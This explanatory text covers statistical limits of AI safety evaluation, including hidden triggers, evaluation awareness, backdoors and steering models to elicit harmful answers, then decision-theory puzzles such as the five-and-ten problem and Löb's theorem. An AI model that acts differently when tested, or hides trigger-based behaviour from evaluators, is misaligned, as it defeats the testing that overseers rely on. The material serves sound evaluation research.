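An evaluator who can run the new policy can test its behavior directly instead of inferring it from another policy's records. Suppose the support company runs the successor on 1,000 test requests, with its tools disconnected, and finds no case where it reveals one customer's details to another. If the true failure rate were $p$, the chance of 1,000 clean tests would be $(1-p)^{1000}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.3%. The company can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.3%. In general, zero failures in $n$ independent trials gives a 95% upper bound of about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three.

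The bound is weak for very rare failures. A failure that happens once in ten million requests has a 9.5% chance of appearing in a million trials. If it doesn't appear, the upper bound is 3 in a million, which is 30 times the true rate. Lowering the bound to one in ten million would take 30 million trials without a failure. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) cite a figure of over 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. At that volume, a one-in-ten-million failure would happen about 250 times a day.

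The bound also applies only to the population of situations the tests came from. If the company's staff wrote the 1,000 requests, the 0.3% limit applies to the kind of requests that staff write. If the 1,000 tests were 10 requests run 100 times each, they are good evidence about those 10 requests but poor evidence about others.

### A model that behaves differently in use

In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) calculates how wrong an evaluator can be when the tests and real use differ. "Black-box" means the evaluator sees only the model's inputs and outputs. The model behaves differently on some inputs, called triggers, which are rare in testing but common in use. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car tested on mostly snowless roads and then sold in a snowy region.

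| Symbol | Meaning | Worked case |
|---|---|---|
| $m$ | Number of tests, drawn at random from the test population | 1,000 |
| $\varepsilon$ | Largest possible share of triggers in testing | 0.0001 |
| $\delta$ | Smallest possible share of triggers in use | 0.2 |
| $\ell_0,\ \ell_1$ | Average loss on ordinary inputs and on triggers, from 0 to 1 | 0 and 1 |
| $L$ | Loss gap, the difference between $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$ | 1 |
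| $R,\ \hat R$ | True average loss in use, and the evaluator's estimate of it | |

Srivastava proves that for any method of estimation there is a model, either a safe one or an unsafe one, for which the expected error is at least

$$\mathbb E\,|\hat R-R|\;\ge\;\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

In the worked case, this is $0.05\times 0.905$, or about 0.045. If the loss is 1 for harm and 0 for no harm, the error in the rate of harm is about 4.5 percentage points.

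The proof compares a safe model, which never does harm, with an unsafe one that is identical except that it always does harm on triggers. There is a 90.5% chance that 1,000 tests include no trigger. In that case both models give the same results, so the evaluator has to give them the same estimate, although their true rates of harm in use are 0 and 20%. An estimate of 0 is right for the safe model and 20 points too low for the unsafe one, while an estimate of 10% is off by 10 points for each. No estimate brings the average error across the two models below 10 points. Multiplying this by the 90.5% chance gives a minimum average error of about 0.09. Srivastava's bound is half as large because the proof first reduces the estimate to a choice between the two models, which weakens the bound.

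After 1,000 clean tests, the rule of three would put the unsafe model's failure rate below 0.3%. This is correct for the test population, where the rate is 0.01%, but the rate in use is 20%. A 95% chance of encountering at least one trigger would require about 30,000 tests, and encountering one would show that triggers exist but not how common they are in use.

This bound is for a passive evaluator, who draws test inputs at random. An adaptive evaluator chooses each input in light of the model's earlier answers. For that case Srivastava proves a lower bound of

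$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-m\varepsilon).$$

The proof uses a model whose triggers are scattered among all possible inputs as if at random, so no strategy for choosing questions improves the odds of hitting one. In the worked case the bound is 0.0000225, about 2,000 times smaller than for the passive evaluator. Such triggers are, on average, as rare in use as in testing, so missing them causes little error. The theorem therefore leaves open whether a good questioner could find a trigger that is common in use.

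A third result uses cryptography to hide triggers that are common in use. Each input has two parts, and it is a trigger if applying a certain function to the second part gives the first. The function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret key. Whoever supplies the inputs in use holds the key and can make every input a trigger, so $\delta=1$, yet an evaluator with realistic computing power has almost no chance of finding one. This assumes that such functions exist, which nobody has proved. It also assumes that the evaluator cannot compute the function, since otherwise they could pick any second part and compute the matching first part. The result fits a model deliberately built with a hidden trigger better than one that learned bad behavior in training.

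All three results concern the worst case. As Srivastava acknowledges, they do not show that ordinary trained models have hidden triggers. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is one way a real model could come close to having one. But the proofs assume that the unsafe model is indistinguishable from the safe one on every other input. A car that drives dangerously in snow may well drive somewhat worse in heavy rain, and an evaluator could notice that.

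### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

When the tests come from the right population, an evaluator can learn more from them than the rule of three suggests. A language model's answers vary, so a query that it refuses once might still produce a harmful answer one time in 10,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the query's elicitation probability. Two queries that passed a test can have very different elicitation probabilities, and an evaluator can use the highest ones in a small test to estimate the highest ones in a larger set.

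Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the riskiest 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least $10^{-6}$ and the riskiest 0.1% of at least $10^{-4}$. Going from the riskiest query in 100 to the riskiest in 1,000 multiplies the exponent by two-thirds, from −6 to −4. If the pattern continues, the exponent will be about −2.67 for the riskiest query in 10,000 and −1.78 for the riskiest in 100,000. That last query would produce a harmful answer about 1.7% of the time, even though asking each of the original 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have produced none.

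The method finds this pattern by fitting a straight line. It turns each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises as $p$ rises. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries with a score above $\psi$, then for the highest scores

$$\ln S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b.$$

Jones and colleagues fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the score of the riskiest of $n$ queries, they set $S$ to $1/n$ and solve, which gives $\psi_n=-(\ln n+b)/a$. The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. In this theory, a distribution's tail can take three general shapes, and the line corresponds to one of them, the Gumbel shape. Using it here is therefore an assumption, though one the researchers could check against larger sets of queries.

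In the main test, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then calculated how likely several Claude models were to respond with one particular harmful sentence. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, from 100 to 1,000 queries, 72% were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses were very large. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time. The extreme-value method, which fits a line to the top ten scores, underestimated it 34% of the time.

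A model can word the same instructions in many ways, so the probability of one fixed sentence, though easy to compute, is not the real concern. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled hundreds of answers per query and looked for a telltale keyword anywhere in them. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about when the riskiest query's probability would exceed one half. They also tried 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set up a model for a particular job, and asked the model multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error rose to 14 points when no prompt in the test set had made the model favor the bad option, which is when a forecast matters most.

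### Making rare answers common

The forecasts need an elicitation probability for each query, and measuring a small one by repeated sampling takes many samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show that testing one answer per request can miss much of a model's harmful behavior. They put 313 harmful requests to five models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely response to each. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

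To estimate such probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues make an unsafe version of the model. They compare the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, on harmful and harmless requests. The difference gives a direction associated with refusing. Partly removing that direction as the model runs, a form of activation steering, makes harmful answers more common. They then sample from the steered model and correct the result with importance weights, as in estimates from records. Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of 0.0001 in the original model and 0.2 in the steered one. In 500 samples from the steered model, about 100 will be harmful. Each has a weight of 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005, so the estimate is $100\times0.0005/500$, which equals the original probability of 0.0001.

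The steered model here is the logging policy and the original model is the target policy. Angell and colleagues can choose their logging policy and know both models' probabilities exactly, while the support company had to accept whatever its older agent had done. They keep the weights moderate by mixing in some of the original model's probabilities, or by steering only the start of an answer. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000. The comparison is weakest for the rarest harms. If the probability of a harmful answer is one in 10,000, the 10,000 plain samples they used as a reference would contain only about one, and they left out requests for which those samples contained none.

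Liu and colleagues retested the method on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 samples per estimate, alongside their own method, weighted ensemble sampling. The table shows how far the average of five estimates was from a reference based on 10,000 plain samples.

| Type of request | Reference rate of harm | Error with steering | Error with weighted ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 31% | 14% |
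| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 44% | 16% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 129% | 26% |

The reference for illegal goods rests on only 25 harmful answers, so it could easily be off by 20% itself.

The weighted ensemble method estimates how often a model gives harmful answers without changing the model. It pauses the model partway through writing many answers and copies those that look as if they might turn harmful. If there are 10 of these among 1,000 half-written answers, each with a weight of 0.001, the method might replace the 10 with 500 copies that share their total weight of 0.01, and keep 500 of the other 990 to share the remaining 0.99. The model then continues all 1,000 separately, and the total weight of the answers that end up harmful is the estimate. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the method groups the answers, but bad grouping makes it useless in practice.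 In a test on a small story-writing model, where about one story in 80,000 was toxic, random grouping gave an estimate of zero in 91% of runs. Grouping by the model's internal activations early on, and later by how toxic the text already was, brought the average of 40 runs to within about 4% of the reference rate. Even then, the spread between runs was larger than the rate itself, so any single run could be badly wrong.

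Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, go further than steering and train a modified copy of the model to produce the rare event. Training requires no examples of the event, only a signal that indicates which changes make it more likely. Most of the events they tested were the appearance of a particular word in a short text. Such events have little to do with safety, but they allowed the researchers to calculate reliable reference values for probabilities as low as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million, the method needed on average over 800 times less computing than plain sampling, even counting the computing used for training. With 128 samples, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of 15 of the true value. For events that required three particular words, the savings were much smaller, at most 35-fold, and the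 method needed more computing than plain sampling for the more common of these events.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts techniques from statistical physics and describes the field as still in its infancy. Yang and colleagues tested its method, which repeatedly alters existing texts, and found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

A method that makes a failure more common can also concentrate on one way of failing and miss others. Suppose a model can leak a password by printing it or by hiding it in a web link, each with a probability of one in a million. If the modified copy has learned only to print passwords, nearly every estimate will be about one in a million, half the true rate. The weights and the effective sample size will look stable because both depend only on the samples drawn. Yang and colleagues warn that the effective sample size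 can stay high no matter how much the copy has missed.

Liu and colleagues measured a similar problem by widening the definition of a toxic story after drawing the samples. Under the widest definition, the steering method's error rose from 3% to 58% because it had favored stories that were toxic under the narrow definition. The weighted ensemble's error under that widest definition was 1% to 2% when it used internal activations, because it had sampled from the original model throughout.

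### Rare situations and new ones

All of these methods take the population of situations as given. Jones and colleagues assume that the test queries and the queries in use come from the same source, and they did not study the effect of changing the source. Under that assumption, the riskiest query in 100,000 is a more extreme version of queries already in the test, so the trend among the riskiest test queries is evidence about it. That trend does not cover new kinds of situations. If the support company starts serving hospitals, a line fitted to requests from online shoppers does not show what the agent does with medical records.

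Extrapolation can fail even within one population if a small part of it behaves differently. Suppose one query in 20,000 is in a language that the model's safety training never covered. A test of 900 queries would include none of them about 96% of the time, but a set of 90,000 would include four or five on average. A forecast based on the test would miss the risk from these queries because the way risk rises among the other queries would give no sign of it.

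The rule of three still holds for a small group like this, because the group is part of the population from which the tests came. For a new kind of situation, the evaluator has to add a separate term. If a share $q$ of the situations in use are of a kind that the tests could not have included, and the tests found no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate in use is about

$$(1-q)\,\frac{3}{n}+q.$$

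With 1,000 tests and $q=2\%$, the bound is 2.3%. A million tests would lower it only to 2.0%. Unseen situations leave the same kind of gap here that untried actions, the successor's deletions, left in the estimate from the log.

It is not always obvious whether a situation is rare or new. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to get around the safety training. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, one model, Phi-4, had a probability of harm of about one in a million with one wording and 19% with the riskiest rewording. An estimate for one wording can therefore be a poor guide to the risk of another. They then used 30% of the rewordings to forecast the highest risk in the other 70%, and the forecasts were reliable. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every question had versions in both groups. The result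 is good evidence that the forecasts work for new wordings of familiar questions, but only weak evidence that they work for new questions.

If people can name the missing situation, the evaluator can test it directly. The maker of the self-driving car can run 500 tests in snow, measure the failure rate there, and multiply that rate by how often customers will drive in snow, rather than wait for snow to turn up in one test out of 10,000. Srivastava's passive bound no longer applies, because the evaluator isn't drawing inputs at random. For situations that nobody has thought of, Jones and colleagues suggest sampling from past use or a small public trial, but they note that attackers may change their queries in response to the model.

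### What access to a model's internals could add

Steering and training a modified copy both require the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior, which outside evaluators often can't get. An evaluator who has them can raise the probability of a rare answer to a given query and calculate exactly how likely the original model was to give it. But steering doesn't supply queries that nobody thought to ask, and the evaluator still has to recognize harm in the answers. Angell and colleagues used other language models as judges and acknowledge that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could do harm that such a judge would miss.

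Internal activations can also help when the rare event depends on the input. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimate how often inputs from a specified source lead a small model to choose a particular next word, at rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Methods that search through possible inputs often find none that produce the word, so they estimate a rate of zero. An existing method that uses activations splits each input's activations into two parts and recombines them, so that 1,000 inputs give a million combinations. It treats the two parts as independent, which they may not be, and it tends to overestimate rare events. Parulekar and Liu's method moves in stages toward activations that would produce the word, and it was less biased. But the recombination method did better when they penalized underestimates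 more heavily, as an evaluator worried about catastrophic harm might.

Activations might also reveal a hidden trigger. Srivastava considers a detector that reads the model's internal state and flags inputs that have set off the unsafe behavior. Suppose it flags 95% of triggers and 5% of ordinary inputs. If it flags 23% of the inputs in real use, then the share of triggers is

$$\frac{0.23-0.05}{0.95-0.05}=20\%.$$

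The evaluator would need known examples of triggers to establish the 95% figure, and a sample of inputs from real use, which the black-box evaluator in the earlier bounds didn't have. An evaluator who had that sample and could see whether each result was harmful wouldn't need a detector, because about 740 inputs would be enough to estimate the rate of harm to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. Srivastava's theorem for the detector requires about 49,000 inputs from use and as many from testing. In the worked case, only about five of those test inputs would be triggers, which is too few to measure how much harm triggers do, and the proof doesn't account for this. A detector would be more useful for harms that are hard to see in the output, or for stopping the model before it acts.

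## Why an agent that reasons by proof can reject the better action

An evaluator can run a model to see what it does, but an agent has to value its options before it takes any of them. Even an agent that knows its own program perfectly and makes no mistakes in logic can take five dollars when it could have had ten, because of a valid proof about its own choice.

### Five dollars or ten

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about how much money it gets. The agent and its world are both computer programs, and the agent can read the code of both. Let $A$ be the bill the agent takes and $U$ the amount the world pays. The world's program pays $5 for the $5 bill and $10 for the $10 bill. In the version that Demski and Garrabrant use, the agent looks for proofs of statements of the form

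$$(A=5\to U=x)\ \text{and}\ (A=10\to U=y),$$

where $x$ and $y$ can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with $x$ greater than $y$, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

The arrow means "if ... then" in classical logic, where "if X then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false. So when X is false, the statement is true whatever Y is. The table shows what this means for the two bills.

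| The agent takes | "If it takes $5, it gets $5" | "If it takes $10, it gets $10" | "If it takes $10, it gets $0" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The $5 bill | True | True | True |
| The $10 bill | True | True | False |

The last statement is true of any agent that takes the $5, and so is "if it takes $10, it gets a million dollars". In ordinary speech we would reject both, because we mean to ask what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. For a program that can only return 5, choosing differently is logically impossible, and philosophers call a conditional with an impossible premise a counterpossible. Soares and Fallenstein point out in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* that some counterpossible questions still seem to have sensible answers. For example, we can imagine how internet encryption would fail if every problem with easily checked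 solutions were also easy to solve, and that reasoning would still seem right if somebody proved the supposition false. But classical logic gives no basis for preferring its conclusion to any other, because a falsehood implies everything.

The agent could avoid the difficulty by imagining other programs in its place and checking what payoffs they would get. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, accepts that this would work for a choice this simple, but wants a theory for agents that can recognize copies of themselves. Soares and Fallenstein describe two identical programs playing a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a program that defects against a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. An agent that treats its opponent's chance of cooperating as a fixed number $p$ expects $2p$ from cooperating and $2p+1$ from defecting,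 so it defects, as does its copy, and each gets 1. An agent that reasons about its own program can prove "if this program cooperates, I get 2" and "if it defects, I get 1", so it cooperates. Many decision theorists think defecting is rational even against a copy. Those who disagree developed updateless decision theory, or UDT, in which an agent considers what would follow if its whole decision procedure gave a certain answer.

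### Löb's theorem

The proof that the agent takes the $5 depends on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It appeared in so many papers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, that MIRI (2015) published an introduction by Patrick LaVictoire to explain why. The theorem concerns what a system of axioms can prove about its own proofs. Let $\Box P$ mean that $P$ is provable in some such system, for instance Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. If the system can prove that a proof of $P$ would make $P$ true, then it can prove $P$:

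$$\Box(\Box P\to P)\to\Box P.$$

Löb's theorem is surprising because we might expect any trustworthy system to be able to prove "if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true" about itself. A consistent system cannot prove this even when $P$ is "0 = 1", because by the theorem it could then also prove that 0 = 1. The theorem applies only when the system *proves* $\Box P\to P$, not whenever $\Box P\to P$ is true. *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* sets a puzzle in which overlooking this distinction leads to the conclusion that 2 = 1.

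The proof of the theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself.

1. Logicians can construct a sentence $S$ that is equivalent to "if $S$ is provable, then $P$".
2. Suppose $S$ is provable. Then "if $S$ is provable, then $P$" is provable too. The system can also check the proof of $S$, and so prove that $S$ is provable. Combining these gives a proof of $P$.
3. The system can carry out step 2 itself, so it proves "if $S$ is provable, then $P$ is provable".
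4. We assumed that it proves "if $P$ is provable, then $P$". With step 3, this gives "if $S$ is provable, then $P$".
5. That statement is equivalent to $S$, so the system has proved $S$ and can verify that it has done so.
6. By step 4, it has now proved $P$.

These steps rely on three simple assumptions about provability. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that standard logics of knowledge and belief share them, and that these logics become inconsistent once they allow sentences that refer to themselves. For example, a logic of knowledge has the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. Löb's argument then shows that the agent knows every statement, including false ones.

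Löb's theorem can affect the choice of even a very simple agent. *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* reduces the problem to the rule "if I can prove I will take $5, then I'll take $5". Suppose the agent otherwise takes the $10. The proof system can show from the agent's code that if there is a proof that the agent takes the $5, the agent will take it. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove that the agent takes the $5. The agent finds this proof and takes the $5 without comparing the two amounts.

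### The derivation

Demski and Garrabrant's agent does compare the bills, but ends up in the same place. Let $P$ be the statement

$$(A=5\to U=5)\ \text{and}\ (A=10\to U=0).$$

1. Suppose $P$ is provable. An agent that searches for long enough will find a proof.
2. $P$ gives the $5 bill a value of 5 and the $10 bill a value of 0, so the agent takes the $5.
3. The world pays $5, which makes the first half of $P$ true.
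4. The agent does not take the $10, so the second half is true because its "if" part is false.
5. Both halves of $P$ are therefore true. The system can work through steps 1 to 4 by reading the two programs, so it proves $\Box P\to P$.
6. By Löb's theorem, the system proves $P$.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The value of 0 for the $10 bill is a spurious counterfactual, made true by its own proof.

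The world's program also gives a simple proof that taking the $10 yields $10, so the agent can prove both "if I take $10, I get $10" and "if I take $10, I get $0". Both can be true only if the agent doesn't take the $10, so together they prove that it doesn't.

More time to think doesn't help, because the agent takes the $10 by default when its search is too short to find a proof, but always takes the $5 when the search is long enough. Experience doesn't correct the mistake either, because the agent expects $5, receives $5, and gets no evidence about taking the $10, much as the support company's log had no evidence about deletions.

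### Which agents the argument affects

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheat slightly in their example. The agent takes the $5 if it finds a certain kind of proof and the $10 if it doesn't, so a self-fulfilling proof can only lead it to take the $5. With an agent that treats the two options more evenly, the result depends on how it searches for proofs.

Benson-Tilsen studied an agent that can find out whether any statement is provable. For each action, the agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. If it is provable that the agent won't take an action, then every payoff for that action is provable, and the agent records whichever one it checks first. Suppose the agent chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, the possible payoffs are 0, 5 and 10, and it takes the $10 in a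 tie. Benson-Tilsen's theorem then implies that the agent takes the $5 if it checks 0 first for the $10 bill and either 5 or 10 first for the $5 bill. It takes the $10 in the other seven of the nine combinations.

Benson-Tilsen also proves that checking the highest possible payoff first for every action is the only approach that guarantees the best action whatever the payoffs are. With this approach, a proof that the agent won't take the $10 would make the $10 look as good as possible, so the agent would take it, contradicting the proof. A sound system, which proves only true statements, therefore contains no such proof. The chicken rule protects an agent similarly, by making it take any action it proves it won't take.

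The derivation also requires the agent to know something about its own proof search. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that the usual argument confuses "$P$ is provable" with "this particular search finds a proof of $P$". The objection is right about agents that stop at the first value they prove for each action. For these agents, a spurious proof must come before the natural one, and the system must be able to prove that it does. Benson-Tilsen marks the two steps of the derivation where this matters. The objection does not apply to an agent that checks every proof up to a sufficient length and responds to any proof favoring the $5.

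The earliest agent of this kind was safe from this problem. The programmer Vladimir Slepnev described it in a 2010 forum post, *What a reduction of "could" could look like*. The agent proves as many payoffs as it can within a limit on proof length, then takes the action with the highest one. If it could prove that it would not take some action, it could also prove an enormous payoff for that action and would then take it, contradicting the proof. Slepnev called this reason "very weird". A year later, in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev noted that the length limit was an arbitrary number in the code, and that an agent without one might stop at a "silly" proof before reaching a "serious" one.

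*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012) describes an agent that rejects the better action because of a spurious proof, a danger it says Benja Fallenstein was the first to point out. The agent receives a proof from a separate program and, if the proof validly shows that some action is best, takes that action. One action yields 5 and the other yields 10. The separate program searches only for a proof that the first action yields 5 and that anything else yields at most 5. By Löb's theorem it finds one, so the agent takes the first action and gets 5 instead of 10.

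Slepnev's proof-finding program was malicious, but one that isn't malicious could have the same effect. Suppose the agent looks for short proofs first, and the world does a long calculation before it pays $10. The natural proof gets longer because it must include the steps of the calculation. The spurious proof stays about the same length because it doesn't need any steps about what happens when the agent takes the $10. If the calculation ended in a payment of $0 instead, the same spurious proof would lead the agent to the right choice.

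Fallenstein's *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* explains why some agents cannot make this mistake. A satisficer, which accepts any result above a set standard, might take an action only if it can prove that the action yields at least $7. It relies only on a proof about the action it takes, so it could not take the $5 bill without proving something false. But an agent that keeps to a fallback action unless it can prove that another is better must also evaluate the action it rejects. If its fallback is the $10 bill, it can prove that taking that bill yields only $1, and so take the $5 bill. This matters because a realistic agent will rarely be able to prove that an action is the best, and keeping to the current plan unless another is provably better sounds like a cautious alternative.

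### True statements, bad valuations

An agent that rejects the better bill for this reason has no false beliefs, and each step of its proof is valid. The statement "If I take the $10, I get $0" is true in classical logic because the agent doesn't take the $10. The agent's mistake is using that statement to estimate what the bill is worth.

A comment on Slepnev's 2010 post shows why checking an agent's statements for truth would not reveal the fault. Suppose the agent relies on a module that assigns probabilities to logical statements, and the module is scored on how little probability it gives to false ones. Action 1 pays 1,000 and action 2 pays 5. The module gives a 99% probability to "action 1 yields 1" and to "action 2 yields 5". The agent therefore takes action 2, which makes both statements true. The module scores well, but the agent gets 5 instead of 1,000. Slepnev replied that such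 a module could be completely truthful "and evil at the same time".

The same problem affects attempts to judge another agent by proof. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always chooses Low, although High would pay 3, Medium 2 and Low 1. An analyst tries to find the program's best action by checking the highest payoff first. If the analyst considers Medium before High, it can prove that "if the program chooses Medium, it gets 3", because the program never chooses Medium. The analyst wrongly concludes that Medium is best. Checking the highest payoff first protects an agent only when it is reasoning about itself, because it can then contradict a proof by acting differently. This program chooses Low whatever the analyst concludes. Similarly, "if the support company's older agent deletes this account, no harm follows" would be true but worthless if that agent could never delete an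 account.

People seldom get stuck like this. Someone who knows they will take the $10 may think, "I'd have to be blind to take the $5". This absurd thought is harmless because it gives a low value to the worse option, but a formal agent can reach an equally absurd conclusion about the better one. Demski and Garrabrant don't expect the ability to infer their own actions to make future machines fail in this way. They use the example to show that we lack a good account of what it means to consider an alternative, even when the agent knows everything about the world and only has to choose the larger amount of money.

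### Agents with limited proofs

Löb's theorem places no limit on the length of a proof, but any real program has limited memory. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proves a version for limited reasoners. Let $\Box_n P$ mean that $P$ has a proof of at most $n$ characters, and let $p(k)$ be a statement about a program whose limit is $k$. If $f$ is a computable function that grows fast enough, then

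$$\vdash\forall k\,\big[\Box_{f(k)}\,p(k)\to p(k)\big]\quad\Rightarrow\quad\exists\hat k:\ \vdash\forall k>\hat k,\ p(k),$$

where $\vdash$ means "the system proves". If the system can prove that a short enough proof of $p(k)$ would always make $p(k)$ true, it can prove $p(k)$ for every limit above some threshold $\hat k$.

Critch's main example is FairBot, a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma against programs whose code it can read. It cooperates if it can prove, within its limit, that its opponent will cooperate. When two FairBots meet and the limit is large enough, both find a proof and cooperate, so in this case a self-fulfilling proof leads to a good result. We might expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect, because each program's choice seems to depend on the other's. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and without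 a hint all of them got it wrong at first.

The same reasoning applies to the five-and-ten problem. Let $p(k)$ be the statement $P$ for an agent that checks every proof of up to $k$ characters. If $p(k)$ has a proof within that limit, the agent finds it and takes the $5, which makes $p(k)$ true. By Critch's theorem, $p(k)$ is then true for every large enough $k$. Since taking the $10 bill yields $10, $p(k)$ can be true only if the agent takes the $5.

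A finite limit therefore doesn't remove the problem in principle. In practice, an agent that reasons by proof couldn't check every proof, even among short ones. An alphabet of 50 symbols allows about $10^{170}$ texts of 100 characters. The agent would have to search selectively, and whether it found a spurious proof would depend on how it searched.

### Would a little uncertainty help?

A common objection is that no real agent can be certain of what it will do. Its hardware might fail, for instance. An agent that reasons with probabilities would value the $10 bill by its expected payoff, given that the agent takes it:

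$$\mathbb E[U\mid A=10]=\sum_u u\,\frac{\Pr(U=u\ \text{and}\ A=10)}{\Pr(A=10)}.$$

If the agent is certain that it will take the $5, the formula again divides by zero. Under standard probability theory, an agent that knows its own program must have this certainty, because every logical truth has a probability of 1. The formula works if the agent has any doubt, however small.

Demski and Garrabrant reply that a well-defined value can still be a bad one. They give the example of an agent that always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. We can put numbers on a similar case with the two bills. Suppose an agent takes the $5 unless such damage makes it take the $10, which happens once in a billion times, and that a damaged agent loses the bill nine times out of ten. Its expected payoff given that it takes the $10 is

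$$\frac{10\times10^{-10}}{10^{-9}}=1.$$

One dollar is less than five, so the undamaged agent takes the $5, and only a damaged agent ever takes the $10. Making damage a thousand times rarer would change nothing, because the probability of damage cancels out of the calculation. The calculation correctly describes agents that take the $10 because they are broken, but it doesn't show what a working agent would get by taking it.

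Uncertainty about the situation doesn't necessarily help either. An agent that is 95% sure it faces a five-and-ten problem can still find the spurious proof for the case where it does. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes the same phenomenon in agents that use a simulated betting market to assign probabilities to logical statements. A trader in this market can bet that an action would turn out badly without losing money, because the agent then avoids the action and the bet is never tested.

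A reader called Gurkenglas raised a stronger version of the objection in the comments on *Decision Theory* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018), an online post in the Embedded Agency series. In this proposal, the agent always takes each bill with at least a tiny probability $\varepsilon$, and it looks for a proof of how its expected payoff depends on the probabilities it chooses. Suppose it proves that the $5 bill is worth 5 and the $10 bill is worth 0. It then takes the $5 with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and expects $5-5\varepsilon$. But the $10 bill is actually worth 10, so the agent's true expected payoff is $5+5\varepsilon$. Proving this valuation would no longer make it true, so the derivation fails at step 4.

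Garrabrant answered that this is exploration rather than uncertainty, because the agent actually takes the $10 sometimes. If it only believed that it might take the $10, that belief would be unjustified. Gurkenglas replied that $\varepsilon$ could be infinitesimal, smaller than any positive real number, so that the agent would never explore in practice but could still do the calculation.

Garrabrant then gave the agent a twin with the same code and added a rule that both get nothing if they choose differently. Let $p$ be the agent's probability of taking the $10. Because their code is identical, the agent can prove that they act alike, which gives an expected payoff of $5+5p$. But it might also prove, by Löb's theorem, that the twin takes the $5, which gives $5-5p$. If the agent takes the $5 when its proofs conflict, the twin does too, which makes the conclusion of the spurious proof true.

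Gurkenglas objected that each twin would have its own random source, so neither could prove exactly what the other would do. The disagreement is about whether a theory may assume a source of randomness that is independent of everything else in the world, including copies of the agent. With that assumption, the agent can vary its own action while the rest of the world stays the same. Garrabrant complained that this assumes a separation between the agent and its environment, which a theory of agents that are part of their world was supposed to explain.

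## Proposed repairs to an agent's reasoning about rejected actions

An older repair also stops an agent from proving that it will leave the $10 bill, but without using randomness. If the agent finds such a proof, it takes the bill, which makes the proof's conclusion false.

### Playing chicken

Vladimir Nesov, a contributor to the same online forum as Slepnev, worked out the chicken rule in 2011. Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* builds the rule into an agent that can find out whether any given statement is provable. In the example with the two bills, the agent follows three steps, and the first is the chicken rule.

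1. If it is provable that the agent won't take one of the bills, it takes that bill at once.
2. Otherwise, it finds a provable payoff for each bill.
3. It takes the bill with the higher payoff.

A proof of the spurious statement "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0" would again let the system prove that the agent won't take the $10. The first step would then make the agent take it, so the system would have proved something false. A sound system proves nothing false, so it can't prove the spurious statement. The agent finds that taking the $5 yields $5 and taking the $10 yields $10, so it takes the $10.

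The first step matters even though the agent never has to act on it. The agent cannot make this argument itself, because the argument assumes that the agent's proof system is sound, and by Löb's theorem the system cannot prove that. So an outsider can predict that the agent will take the $10, but the agent cannot.

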